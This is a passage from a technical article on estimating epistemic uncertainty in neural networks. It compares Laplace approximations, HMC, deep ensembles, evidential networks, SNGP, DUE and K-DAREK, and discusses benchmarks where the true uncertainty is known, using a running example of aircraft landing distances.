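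1 / (1 + exp(−z)), where z = g / √(1 + πv/8)

Far from the data, the gap and its standard deviation both grow in proportion to distance, so z levels off. In the earlier example, the gap at distance t was t. If its standard deviation is t/2, the confidence at t = 10 falls from 0.99995 to 0.95, and it never exceeds 0.96 at any distance. The decisions stay the same because z is zero exactly where g is zero, so an engineer can add this correction to a trained network without losing accuracy.

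A ceiling of 0.96 is still high for an input unlike anything in the training data. In this example, the confidence also rises with distance, from 0.72 at t = 1 towards the ceiling. The proven limit can be much weaker, because it depends on the direction in which the weights are least uncertain. If the weight vector has length 5 and the smallest standard deviation in any direction is 0.5, the theorem guarantees only that confidence stays below about 0.9999999.

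Kristiadi and colleagues show that a wider prior lowers confidence far from the training data, but it also makes the network underconfident on familiar inputs. Their theory covers only two classes, though they report similar results in experiments with more. A last-layer method also uses only the features that the earlier layers produce. If those layers produce the same features for a strange input as for a familiar one, the error bars will be equally narrow for both.

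### When a better posterior gives worse predictions

The HMC experiments tested whether crude approximations explain all these failures, using image and text classifiers that were small even by 2021 standards. On data similar to the training data, the near-exact posterior beat both standard training and deep ensembles. The ensembles' predictions were closer to HMC's than those of standard variational inference were, although many researchers regard ensembles as non-Bayesian.

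The HMC network was more than 5 percentage points more accurate than a conventionally trained network on clean images, but less accurate on corrupted ones. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) reports that on heavily pixelated images, the HMC network classified 44 percent correctly and the conventionally trained network 69 percent.

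They trace much of the problem to inputs that never varied in training. In a standard collection of handwritten digits, the pixels near the border are always black, or zero. The weight on such a pixel is always multiplied by zero, so the data contain no information about it and its posterior equals its prior. If noise then brightens the border, the network multiplies the new values by random weights. For example, 100 border pixels with value 0.5 and weights with a standard deviation of 1 add a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 to a neuron's input.

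In a model that is linear in its weights, such as Gaussian process regression, these random amounts average to zero, so the mean prediction stays the same and only the error bar widens, as it should. In a ReLU network they don't cancel, because ReLU sets negative inputs to zero. A neuron whose input would otherwise be zero now has an average output of 2. Conventional training avoids this problem because its penalty on large weights pushes unused weights to zero. Deep ensembles also avoid it because each member is trained this way.

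Izmailov and colleagues proposed a prior with little variance along directions in which the training inputs don't vary. With this prior, the Bayesian networks were competitive with ensembles in most of their tests, but they still did worse than a single conventional network on images with altered contrast.

A weight of zero keeps meaningless noise from affecting predictions, but it can also hide a warning. Suppose one input is a fault light that never came on in training. Every ensemble member will have a weight near zero on it, so when the light comes on, each member predicts what it did before and their disagreement doesn't increase. The HMC network's predictions would scatter, which hurts accuracy but helps in deciding when to hand over control. In the earlier HMC study, Bayesian networks detected out-of-distribution inputs well even though they classified shifted ones badly.

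### What do different random starts capture?

Deep ensembles have worked well in practice, and Gillis and Trappenberg treat them as the gold standard in their survey. It is less obvious why changing only the random initialization should measure ignorance about the world. Jain and Bates (2025) offer a frequentist explanation in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, based on how much predictions would vary with different training data.

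In ensembles and Bayesian networks, *mutual information* measures epistemic uncertainty. It is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, where entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. If two networks give an event probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.5, with entropy 0.693, while each network's own entropy is 0.325. The difference, 0.368, is the epistemic uncertainty. If both networks give 0.5, the difference is zero.

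Jain and Bates imitate new training data with the *bootstrap*, which gives the existing examples random weights and retrains the model. They prove that with enough data, the bootstrap estimate matches the Bayesian one, and that both shrink in proportion to 1/n for n examples. For the proof, they assume that the model can represent the truth and that only one set of parameters does so, but they acknowledge that both assumptions are doubtful for neural networks.

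The bootstrap estimate splits exactly into a part from the random start and a part from reweighting the data. On four tasks, Jain and Bates trained an ensemble on every reweighted data set and compared the two parts across test inputs.

| Task | Data part relative to random-start part | Ordinary ensemble relative to random-start part |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday images (CIFAR-10) | 0.21 | 0.94 |
| Images in 1,000 classes (ImageNet) | 0.50 | 0.91 |
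| Skin lesions | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| News topics | 0.42 | 0.88 |

Together, the columns imply that an ordinary ensemble captures very roughly 54 to 78 percent of the bootstrap total. The share is lowest for skin lesions, which had only 900 training images. The ensemble also ranked test inputs in nearly the same order as the random-start part did, and a ranking is often enough to decide which cases to send to a human.

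Jain and Bates conclude that training a bigger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than collecting more data. That may be right for uncertainty that comes from random initialization, since averaging more networks makes the prediction more stable. But a bigger ensemble can't correct an error that all its networks make, and the bootstrap can't reveal one, because it retrains the same kind of model on examples drawn from the same data.

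### Members that agree can be wrong together

Suppose a landing needs 7,000 feet, and two models predict 6,600 and 6,800. Their squared errors are 160,000 and 40,000, which average 100,000. The ensemble predicts 6,700, with a squared error of 90,000. This is 10,000 less than the models' average, and 10,000 is the variance of the two predictions. An engineer who sees only the predictions would calculate a standard deviation of 100 feet, but the ensemble is wrong by 300 feet. If both models had predicted 6,700, the standard deviation would have been zero and the ensemble would still have been wrong by 300 feet.

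*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) applies the same split to language models. It divides the average ensemble member's excess loss, meaning the loss above the minimum set by the randomness of language, into two parts. The *visible* part is how much pooling the members' predictions lowers the loss, which depends on their disagreement. The *invisible* part is the excess loss that remains after pooling. Models of limited size share some errors because none of them can represent the true distribution, and neither the members' disagreement nor a Bayesian posterior over the same family of models can reveal those errors.

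The team made 72 comparisons between public language models, mostly in pairs, and trained its own small models that predict one character at a time. In every family, the visible part of the loss (disagreement) and the invisible part both shrank as a power of the number of parameters, and the invisible part shrank faster. For the Qwen models, the exponents were 0.118 for the visible part and 0.276 for the invisible part, so a model ten times larger would have 24 percent less visible loss and 47 percent less invisible loss. If disagreement made up 20 percent of the total loss in the smaller model, it would make up about 26 percent in the larger one.

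Disagreement therefore becomes a better guide to a language model's total error as models grow, but the share of that error it accounts for is uncertain. Calculating the share requires the minimum possible loss, which nobody knows. Plausible values for that loss range from 0.26 to 0.33 in the paper's units. The exponents for disagreement don't depend on it. Disagreement was also higher on specialised material such as chess games and chemical formulas, as a warning signal should be. Beyond a moderate amount of training data, adding more hardly changed disagreement.

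Training several large language models from scratch is expensive, so a cheaper approach is to train one model part of the way and then continue it in several versions. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that this removes much of the disagreement. If b/T is the share of training that the members have in common, the share of disagreement lost is about

0.857 × (b/T)^0.445

Splitting the training run halfway through loses 63 percent of the disagreement between ensemble members. Splitting with a tenth of the training left would lose about 82 percent, though this figure extrapolates beyond the measurements. Members that continued by training only small added matrices (LoRA) disagreed only a quarter to a half as much as fully trained branches from the same point. Such an ensemble can look confident mainly because its members share part of their training.

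Rewarding ensemble members for disagreeing increased disagreement at every model size, but mostly by making the individual members worse, so the pooled prediction gained little. More disagreement therefore does not prove that an ensemble has uncovered more of its original error.

### Evidence from a single network

*Evidential networks*, which Sensoy and colleagues introduced in 2018, are designed to estimate epistemic uncertainty from a single pass through one network. For each of K classes, the network outputs a positive number αₖ. These numbers define a Dirichlet distribution over possible lists of class probabilities. The average probability of class k is αₖ/S, where S is the sum of all the α's. A larger S makes the distribution narrower.

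The idea comes from counting. A Bayesian who starts with no preference and sees nₖ examples of each class arrives at αₖ = 1 + nₖ, so S grows with the data. A network has to learn S from labels, however, and no label contains the right amount of evidence. One common loss averages −log pₖ for the correct class over the Dirichlet distribution, then adds λ times a penalty for departing from the uniform distribution. If many examples share the same input and a share qₖ of them belongs to class k, the loss is smallest at

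αₖ = 1 + qₖ/λ

The network's best output doesn't depend on the number of examples. Suppose 100 of 1,000 landings under the same conditions run long and λ is 0.1. The best output is then α = 2 for "long" and 10 for "not long", the same distribution a Bayesian would reach after ten landings. Its standard deviation for the probability of a long landing is about 10 percentage points, but 1,000 landings justify about 1.

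A smaller λ gives narrower error bars, but the engineer has then chosen the amount of evidence by choosing λ. The Bayesian answer needs λ = 1/n, and n differs between common and rare conditions. A perfectly flexible network would have the same S at every training input, so any differences in S come from how the network generalises. At inputs without data, the loss doesn't constrain the α values.

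Evidential networks have also been compared with retrained models, as in a 2024 test by Jürgens and colleagues, described by Jain and Bates, that used bootstrapped networks as the reference. Methods are hard to compare because they report different quantities. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) gives the example of mutual information for Bayesian models and variance for ensembles. Benchmarks where the true uncertainty is known, including one that covers 17 methods, avoid part of this problem.

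### Using disagreement without a proof

An engineer can treat strong disagreement as a reason to hand over control, but can't treat agreement as evidence that the prediction is right. The usefulness of the signal is then a matter for testing. Suppose an airline fixes a disagreement threshold in advance and collects 3,000 randomly chosen landings that fall below it. If none of the predictions is dangerously wrong, the rate of dangerous errors among accepted landings is below one in 1,000, with 95 percent confidence. (At a rate of one in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 landings without an error is 0.999 to the power 3,000, or just under 5 percent.)

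This argument works for an ensemble, dropout or an evidential network, whether or not the method approximates a posterior. A better method accepts more landings at the same error rate. Claims about every input in some region need formal verification, which researchers have developed for some Bayesian networks. The test also covers only the conditions that the airline sampled, so it provides no evidence about a storm like the one at Sugar Land, where all the ensemble members might predict the same wrong distance.

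## Can a network's uncertainty be made to grow with distance from the data?

A Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel becomes less certain as an input moves away from the data. This property is *distance awareness*. An ensemble doesn't have it by design, because nothing in its training makes the members disagree more about unfamiliar inputs. The Gaussian process, however, measures distance between raw inputs, which is a poor guide to similarity for images. *Deep kernel learning*, which Wilson and colleagues introduced in 2016, combines the two kinds of model. A network turns each input x into a list of features h(x), and a Gaussian process works with the features instead of the raw input:

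k(x, x′) = a² exp(−|h(x) − h(x′)|² / 2ℓ²)

Training adjusts the network's weights and the kernel's parameters together. The error bars grow with the distance between an input's features and those of the training data, so the model is distance-aware only if the network maps inputs far from the data to features that are also far from the data's features.

### Two landings with the same features

Suppose a model predicts landing distance from water depth and air temperature, and all the training landings took place at 15 °C. A network can then fit the data perfectly while ignoring temperature and passing only the depth to its output layer as a feature. Now an aircraft lands at −5 °C on a runway where 2 millimetres of water have frozen. The feature is 2, the same as for a training landing in 2 millimetres of water at 15 °C. The output layer receives only the feature, so it must return the same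 prediction and the same uncertainty for both landings, whether it is a Gaussian process, an ensemble or anything else.

A Gaussian process on the raw inputs would assign very different uncertainties to the two landings. With a length scale of 10 degrees for temperature, the icy landing lies two length scales from all the data. Even if engineers had measured every depth at 15 °C, the standard deviation at −5 °C would still be 99 percent of its prior value.

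*Feature collapse* occurs when a network maps clearly different inputs to nearly the same features. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) identified it when they examined why deep kernel learning gave poor uncertainty estimates, in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*. Fitting by marginal likelihood can encourage it. For two noise-free training inputs with amplitude 1 and correlation ρ, the determinant term in the log marginal likelihood is −½ log(1 − ρ²), which rises from 0.14 at ρ = 0.5 to 1.96 at ρ = 0.99. If the two outputs are equal, the term that measures fit also improves as ρ rises, so maximising the marginal likelihood favours networks that move the two inputs' features together.

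*Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026) says that collapse leads to overconfident predictions on new data, and limits the network's Lipschitz constant as part of the remedy. That limit can't prevent collapse by itself, because the network that ignores temperature already has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

### Bounding distances from both sides

A network can't collapse if there are positive constants c₁ and c₂ such that, for every pair of inputs,

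c₁|x − x′| ≤ |h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ c₂|x − x′|

The upper limit keeps the features from changing abruptly, and the lower limit keeps different inputs apart. The best-known method that aims for both is the *spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process* (SNGP), from *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020). It relies on *residual blocks*, which add a correction g(x) to their input x to give x + g(x), where g is a small network.

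Suppose g has a Lipschitz constant b below 1, and two inputs are a distance d apart. Their corrections then differ by at most bd. Adding the corrections can bring the two inputs closer by at most bd, or move them further apart by at most bd, so the new distance lies between (1 − b)d and (1 + b)d. After K such blocks:

(1 − b)ᴷ d ≤ |h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ (1 + b)ᴷ d

*Spectral normalization* keeps b small. After each training step, the software estimates the spectral norm of every weight matrix and scales the matrix down if the norm exceeds a limit c. If g contains two weight layers and ReLU, its Lipschitz constant is then at most c². (Other ways of building layers with a limited slope also exist.)

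With ten blocks and b = 0.5, distances may shrink to about 0.001 of their original size (0.5¹⁰) or grow to about 58 times that size (1.5¹⁰). The lower limit is guaranteed, but it is small enough to allow almost complete collapse. For example, an input 20 length scales from the only measurement could end up 0.02 length scales away in feature space. A Gaussian process there would have a standard deviation of only 2 percent of the prior value, compared with nearly 100 percent on the raw input.

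To keep every distance between half and twice its original size over ten blocks, b must be at most 0.067. Such a network barely changes its input, so distances in its feature space have the same problems as pixel distances. Removing a distant pedestrian moved an image by at most 5, which can become at most 9.6 in feature space. With the length scale of 20 used earlier, the kernel would still give the two images a correlation of at least 0.89. A useful image network has to shrink differences that don't matter and stretch those that do, and a tight two-sided bound prevents both.

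Implementations often choose a looser limit. For example, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) run SNGP with a spectral norm limit of 6.0 in *probly*, a software library for uncertainty methods. The derivation needs b below 1, and at b = 1 the lower bound is zero. The correction g(x) = −x has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and adding it to x sends every input to zero. A limit of 6.0 allows this correction, though training may never produce anything like it.

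Many image networks also reduce their input to fewer numbers, and no continuous function can do this without giving some different inputs the same features. For example, a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, and a common residual network reduces it to 512 features. At best, the lower limit can hold on the small part of the input space that real images fill.

*Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026) assumes the two-sided bound, and also offers a simpler design that appends the raw input to the features. The squared distance between two extended feature lists is |h(x) − h(x′)|² + |x − x′|², which is at least the squared distance between the inputs, so the lower constant is at least 1 for any network. This fixes the landing example, because 20 degrees of temperature now count as at least 20 units of distance. For images, however, it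 restores the pixel distance that the network was supposed to replace.

### How SNGP computes its uncertainty

SNGP's output layer approximates a Gaussian process with D random waves, often 1,024 of them:

φᵢ(x) = √(2/D) cos(wᵢ·h(x) + bᵢ)

The software draws the frequencies wᵢ and shifts bᵢ once and never changes them. If it draws them from the right distributions, the product φ(x)·φ(x′) is close to the squared-exponential kernel between the two feature lists. Each class score is a weighted sum of the waves, β·φ(x), and only the weights β are uncertain.

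Each training step has three parts:

1. Adjust the network's weights and the output weights β to reduce the loss.
2. Apply spectral normalization to the network's weight matrices.
3. Update the precision matrix P, which records how much the data have revealed about β.

With two classes, the third part is a Laplace approximation in which P is the identity matrix plus the sum of p(1 − p)φφᵀ over the training examples, where p is the predicted probability. The variance of the score at a new input is v(x) = φ(x)ᵀP⁻¹φ(x). Gillis and Trappenberg explain that SNGP by default shrinks the scores using this variance, which avoids random sampling. The correction, z = g/√(1 + πv/8), has the same form as the one for last-layer uncertainty.

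*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), a longer account of SNGP, treats this combination as an advantage, because the score g measures distance from the boundary between classes, v measures distance from the training data, and both should affect confidence. How much v can lower confidence depends on the prior, however. If v can't exceed 1, a gap of 4 between two class scores gives a confidence of 0.982 close to the data and at least 0.967 far from it. If v can reach 25, confidence for the same gap can fall to 0.77.

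The random waves also let uncertainty shrink far from the data, because each wave extends across the whole feature space and a measurement anywhere provides information about its weight. For a rough calculation in regression, suppose the data inform all 1,024 weights equally and the noise variance equals the prior variance. After n measurements, the standard deviation at any input is 1/√(1 + n/1,024) of its prior value. This fraction is 71 percent for 1,000 measurements and 3 percent for a million, even in regions with no measurements.

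### Three alternatives to random waves

Van Amersfoort and colleagues avoid this problem in their method, DUE (deterministic uncertainty estimation). It keeps the residual blocks and spectral normalization, but its output layer is a sparse Gaussian process whose few representative points lie in feature space. Each point's influence fades with distance, so the uncertainty far from all of them returns to its prior value regardless of the amount of data. In a one-dimensional test, DUE's uncertainty behaved well with both 1,000 and a million training points. However, the representative points have to cover the features of the data, which becomes harder as the number of features grows.

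*Deep deterministic uncertainty* (DDU) estimates uncertainty without a Gaussian process. It trains a classifier with residual blocks and spectral normalization, then fits one bell-shaped distribution to the features of each class. A new input gets high epistemic uncertainty if its features have low density under all these distributions. The spread of the class probabilities separately measures aleatoric uncertainty. This method takes little extra computation, but the density estimate is less reliable when the features of a class don't form a single bell-shaped cloud.

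*Distance-informed Neural Processes* (2025) applies the two-sided bound to neural processes, which are networks that take a set of measurements as input and predict the outputs at new points. It adds a penalty to the training loss that encourages the network to preserve distances. It also requires activation functions such as leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero. The penalty makes collapse less likely, but it doesn't guarantee that the trained network satisfies the bound.

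### Do these networks recognise unfamiliar images?

Postels, Segu and colleagues reported in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2022) that single-network methods of this kind detected out-of-distribution inputs well but were poorly calibrated when the data shifted. More recent assessments disagree about detection too. Gillis and Trappenberg write that SNGP matches a deep ensemble in both calibration and detection, with close to the computation of a single network. Hofman and colleagues got a much less favourable result when they ran many methods under one protocol.

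Each score below is the chance that a method assigns higher uncertainty to a random unfamiliar image than to a random familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. "Near" images resemble the training classes, while "far" images show things such as textures.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified network | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
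| SNGP | 0.847 | 0.884 | 0.752 | 0.767 |
| DDU | 0.899 | 0.935 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.783 | 0.820 |

SNGP did worse than the unmodified network in all four columns. The ImageNet runs started from conventionally trained weights, which may have put SNGP at a disadvantage, but the CIFAR-10 runs started from scratch. All the runs used a spectral norm limit of 6.0, so they test SNGP as people use it rather than the two-sided bound.

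How predictions are turned into an uncertainty score also matters. When Hofman and colleagues replaced the entropy-based score with one that counts only disagreement about the most likely class, SNGP's result on photographs of house numbers fell from 0.884 to 0.568.

Other experiments support the idea more. In *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026), spectral normalization with a residual connection raised one ensemble's detection score for far images from 0.544 to 0.628. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026), a variant of SNGP tracked the known target better than deep kernel learning did.

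### A worst-case bound instead of a probability

Even a perfect two-sided bound on the features would not limit the prediction error, because the true function might change abruptly between two inputs that the network keeps apart. *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh, 2026) instead assumes a Lipschitz constant L for the true function. If the network has the same constant, the runway bound e + (L + M) × d becomes e + 2L × d, where d is the distance to the nearest training point.

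Their network, K-DAREK, is designed to give a tighter bound. Each input variable first passes through its own small network with spectral normalization, and the outputs are summed to give a list of features. Each feature then passes through a *spline*, a curve made of polynomial pieces that join at points called knots. The knots are the features of selected training inputs, so the network's error at those inputs is known.

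Splines have a classical error formula. In the simplest case, the pieces are straight lines. Suppose a line runs through the runway averages at 1 and 3 millimetres of water, and the true slope changes by at most 100 feet per millimetre for each extra millimetre. The error at depth x is then at most

½ × 100 × |x − 1| × |x − 3|

This gives 50 feet at 2 millimetres and 750 feet at 6 millimetres. K-DAREK normally uses cubic pieces, with four knots in the formula and a limit on the fourth derivative. Its total bound is the sum of the spline error, the known errors at the knots, and the first stage's possible error times the spline's Lipschitz constant.

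Besides a correct L, the guarantee assumes that the true function splits into the same two stages, each within its share of the slope limit. Knowing L doesn't establish that. The term for the first stage also allows an error of only L × d per input variable, where L is that stage's constant, while the runway argument would give 2L × d.

### How K-DAREK compares in tests

In one test, Ataei and colleagues trained each model on 1,000 values of cos(x), with x between −2π and 2π. The networks had about 200 parameters each. The Gaussian process, SNGP and DUE used uncertainty bands of three standard deviations.

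| Method | Mean squared error | Test points outside the band | Average half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Gaussian process | 0.002 | 36.4% | 0.02 |
| SNGP | 0.019 | 3.7% | 0.41 |
| DUE | 0.036 | 0 | 1.52 |
| K-DAREK | 0.001 | 0 | 2.07 |

K-DAREK had the smallest error and no violations, but its band is too wide to be useful. A cosine stays between −1 and 1, so predicting zero everywhere with a half-width of 1 would also have had no violations. The Gaussian process's typical error of about 0.04 is surprisingly large given 1,000 noise-free values of such a smooth function, so its kernel was probably badly fitted.

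A much simpler method, with no network, would have given a far narrower guaranteed band here. It uses the nearest measurement as the prediction and L × d, the Lipschitz constant times the distance to that measurement, as the half-width. The cosine has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and a random test point lies about 0.006 from the nearest of the 1,000 measurements, so the average half-width is about 0.006. This advantage shrinks quickly as input variables are added, because with ten of them, halving the typical distance to the nearest measurement takes about 1,000 times as much data.

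Another test placed a bump of height 10 in a gap between the training points, for each of five underlying functions. K-DAREK's band contained the true value everywhere in the gap. SNGP's band missed it at 64 to 79 percent of test points, and DUE's at 54 to 98 percent. The Gaussian process's band was much narrower than K-DAREK's, and it missed no test points for four of the functions and 7.5 percent for the fifth. However, the bump has exactly the shape of a squared-exponential kernel with length scale 2, so the test suited the Gaussian process unusually well.

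Ataei and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 1,000 and with a million training points. With a million, SNGP's uncertainty shrank towards zero even in the gap, as the calculation with random waves suggests. K-DAREK, DUE and a sparse Gaussian process all stayed uncertain there.

On six real data sets, including concrete strength and house prices, K-DAREK's two-layer version had no violations on five and a violation rate of 0.75 percent on the sixth. The Gaussian process's rates ranged from 0.05 to 1.66 percent, and its predictions were more accurate on all six. DUE's rates ranged from 24 to 52 percent. SNGP's typical error was between 0.96 and 1.00 on a scale where always predicting the average scores about 1. It had therefore learned almost nothing, so its violation rates are weak evidence about the method. The paper doesn't give band widths for these data sets, so K-DAREK's low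 rates could again come from very wide bands.

Ataei and colleagues also measured distance awareness directly, as the share of test inputs at which uncertainty rises after a small step away from the nearest training point or representative point. In a task that locates faces in photographs from 20 image features, the share was 100 percent for the Gaussian process and DUE, 93 percent for K-DAREK, 90 percent for SNGP and 53 to 56 percent for ensembles. The measure counts any increase, however small, so a high share doesn't mean the uncertainty is large enough.

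The last test was a driving simulation in which software steers a car to a goal past other cars that follow unknown policies, and uses the error bound to decide how much margin to leave. At the lowest level of acceleration noise, the car collided in 1.1 percent of runs with K-DAREK and 1.8 percent with DAREK, an earlier design by Ataei and colleagues that uses only splines. With 50 runs in each of nine settings, that is about 5 and 8 collisions in 450 runs each, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The K-DAREK car got stuck more often, in 3.5 percent of runs against 2.8 percent, and both cars reached the goal equally often. The comparison doesn't include a Gaussian process, although the original version of this controller used one.

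### If the slope limit is too low

In practice, Ataei and colleagues estimate L from the training data. Without noise, the steepest slope between two measurements can never exceed the true constant, so such an estimate tends to be too low. They tested the effect on noisy values of 10 cos(x), training K-DAREK with different fractions of the estimated constant:

| Share of the estimated constant | Test points outside the band | Average half-width |
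|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.5% | 8.98 |
| 50% | 6.6% | 2.32 |
| 10% | 44.5% | 0.52 |

They attribute the 1.5 percent at the full value to the added noise, which the slope limit doesn't cover. The typical prediction error was 0.58 in all three cases, so an engineer who checked only prediction accuracy would not have noticed that the constant was ten times too low.

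## Which methods do best when the true uncertainty is known?

An engineer can check a model's predictions against test landings, but checking its epistemic uncertainty is much harder. Suppose the model predicts a landing distance of 6,600 feet with an epistemic standard deviation of 100 feet, and the aircraft needs 6,900. The extra 300 feet could be ordinary scatter between landings or an error in the predicted average. Only repeated landings under the same conditions would separate the two, and most data sets have one outcome per input. Even a thousand repeats would reveal only the model's actual error under those conditions, not how large its epistemic uncertainty should have been given the data it had.

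Researchers usually test instead whether a model's uncertainty is higher on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, as in the image tests of SNGP. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) point out that the best possible score for this task is a density ratio, which is how common an input is among the unfamiliar cases divided by how common it is among the familiar ones. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other score catches more unfamiliar inputs at the same false-alarm rate. The ratio depends only on the inputs, so the best possible detector needs no information about the quality of the model's predictions.

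Suppose all the training landings took place by day and the new ones take place at night. The time of day is enough to identify every new landing, but the model predicts both kinds equally well because darkness doesn't change how far an aircraft rolls. Conversely, a network too simple to follow the true curve between 1 and 3 millimetres of water makes large errors at depths it was trained on.

An early version of the image classification benchmark in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) ranks 11 methods on several tasks. One method uses the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far a point lies from the centre of the data, allowing for how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. This method came first at detecting unfamiliar images and last on the other three tasks where it was ranked, including judging which predictions are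 correct.

### Counting the model's own mistakes

*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, a preprint by Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, defines a target that an engineer can calculate when the data are artificial. It starts from all the functions that could have produced the data, each weighted by its probability given those data. *Posterior risk* is the expected loss of the model's prediction, averaged over these plausible functions and over the noise. For squared error, it has three parts:

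posterior risk = σ²(x) + s²(x) + (a(x) − m(x))²

The first part, σ²(x), is the noise variance, or aleatoric uncertainty. The second, s²(x), is the variance of the plausible functions at x. In the third, a(x) is the model's prediction and m(x) is the average of the plausible functions. The second and third parts together are the epistemic uncertainty. For a Gaussian process with exactly the right prior and noise variance, a(x) equals m(x), so the third part is zero.

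At a depth of 6 millimetres, for instance, landing distances might have a standard deviation of 200 feet around their average, while the plausible averages centre on 8,000 feet with a standard deviation of 300. A model that predicts 7,600 feet, 400 below that centre, then has a posterior risk of 200² + 300² + 400² = 290,000. The last two terms are the epistemic part, which totals 250,000, the square of 500 feet. An ensemble whose members all predict about 7,600 feet would give an epistemic estimate close to zero.

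Two common definitions of epistemic uncertainty are incomplete. One is the variance of the plausible functions, which ignores the 400 feet between the prediction and the average of those functions. The other is the squared error against the true function, which can be zero by luck. If the true average at 6 millimetres happens to be 7,600 feet, this error is zero even though the model had no data from landings at that depth.

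### Real inputs, artificial outputs

To know which functions are plausible, Wizgall and colleagues keep the inputs of 13 real data sets, on subjects such as concrete strength and bicycle hire, and replace the outputs:

1. They choose a prior over functions and draw one function from it as the truth.
2. They evaluate that function at the training inputs and add noise with a known variance.
3. They update the same prior with these noisy outputs, which gives the distribution of plausible functions.

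The third step uses the prior that generated the truth, so the distribution is correct by construction. In a check of the sampling, the central 90 percent of the plausible values contained the true value at about 90 percent of the test points.

The true functions come from Gaussian processes, sums of 200 decision trees (whose outputs change in jumps) or small Bayesian neural networks. The noise is constant, rises steadily, peaks in two regions or jumps. The training inputs either cover the whole range or omit the 20% furthest from the centre. The combinations give 13 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 312 tasks, each repeated with 10 random seeds. The team tested 17 methods and tuned each one separately for every task.

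The score is a rank correlation between a method's uncertainty estimates and the true uncertainty at the test inputs. It is 1 if both put the inputs in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. For epistemic uncertainty, the methods scored from 0.16 to 0.69, so even the best ordering was only roughly right. The methods ranked noise levels better, with scores from 0.42 to 0.86.

The two methods that did best on both kinds of uncertainty were a version of SNGP with an added output for the noise level and VLGP, a sparse Gaussian process that models the noise with a second Gaussian process. A plain Gaussian process assumes the same noise everywhere, so it can't rank inputs by noise. But for epistemic uncertainty, it was in the top three with SNGP and VLGP for every family of true functions, including the trees, whose jumps violate its assumption of smoothness. It used the same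 kind of kernel on every data set and fitted the parameters, without access to the kernels that generated the data.

Methods ranked higher when the truth came from a prior like their own. The average rank of the tree-based methods improved from 12.8 to 9.0 when the truth was a sum of trees. The Gaussian process methods improved only from 4.6 to 4.0 when the truth came from a prior like theirs, which is too little to explain their lead.

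Every method's estimates followed the variance of the plausible functions more closely than they followed the full epistemic uncertainty. They therefore missed part of the error in the model's predictions, as the ensemble did in the runway example.

### Why evidential networks came last

The two lowest scores went to an evidential network and to a method that trains a second network to predict the first one's errors. For evidential regression, the mathematics explains much of the failure. The network outputs a predictive distribution with some variance V, and a number ν that divides V between the two kinds of uncertainty:

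aleatoric = V × ν/(1 + ν)

epistemic = V/(1 + ν)

If the total variance V is 100, ν = 1 splits it into 50 for noise and 50 for epistemic uncertainty, while ν = 9 splits it into 90 and 10. Both splits give the same predictive distribution for the next measurement, so no amount of data can determine which is right. An extra penalty in the training loss then lowers ν most where the noise is high, so some of that noise is counted as epistemic uncertainty.

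### Did preserving distances help?

SNGP scored 0.65 for epistemic uncertainty and deep kernel learning scored 0.38, although both put a Gaussian process layer on a network's features. Feature collapse could explain the gap, but so could their different output layers. Wizgall and colleagues therefore retrained eight other neural methods with spectral normalization and, as a control, with a much stronger penalty on large weights.

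Spectral normalization raised the score by 0.10 to 0.11 for the four methods that estimate epistemic uncertainty from a single network's features. The weight penalty raised it by at most about half as much. Spectral normalization did not improve deep ensembles or dropout, which makes sense because their uncertainty comes from disagreement between predictions.

The team also measured how well each network preserved the order of distances between nearby inputs. Spectral normalization improved this for all eight methods. It also cut the prediction error of the four single-network methods by more than half, so better predictions could explain some of the gain in their uncertainty estimates. After the team controlled for accuracy, larger improvements in distance preservation still went with larger gains for the two Laplace approximations, but not for the other two single-network methods.

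These results seem to conflict with the image tests by Hofman and colleagues, in which SNGP was worse than an unmodified network at detecting unfamiliar images. A likely reason is that the distance between two inputs is a better guide to how differently they behave when they are concrete mixtures than when they are images.

### How far the ranking carries

A rank correlation doesn't change if a method divides all its error bars by ten, so a method could lead this benchmark with error bars far too narrow for a safety argument. The plain Gaussian process had such error bars in Ataei and colleagues' cosine test.

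The benchmark also suits Gaussian processes in some respects. The training sets have at most 4,771 examples, so the exact calculation is feasible, and the data are tabular, with at most 21 input variables. Every task is regression with Gaussian noise. The neural networks have at most four residual blocks, and the networks that generate the true functions are even smaller, which may have made those functions unusually smooth. The team plans to release its code and data once the paper is accepted.

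The Gaussian process also did better in tests on small tables with real outputs. It chose more useful examples than dropout or mean-field inference in Foong and colleagues' ship propulsion test, and it predicted more accurately than K-DAREK on all six of Ataei and colleagues' real data sets.

### White wine, red wine

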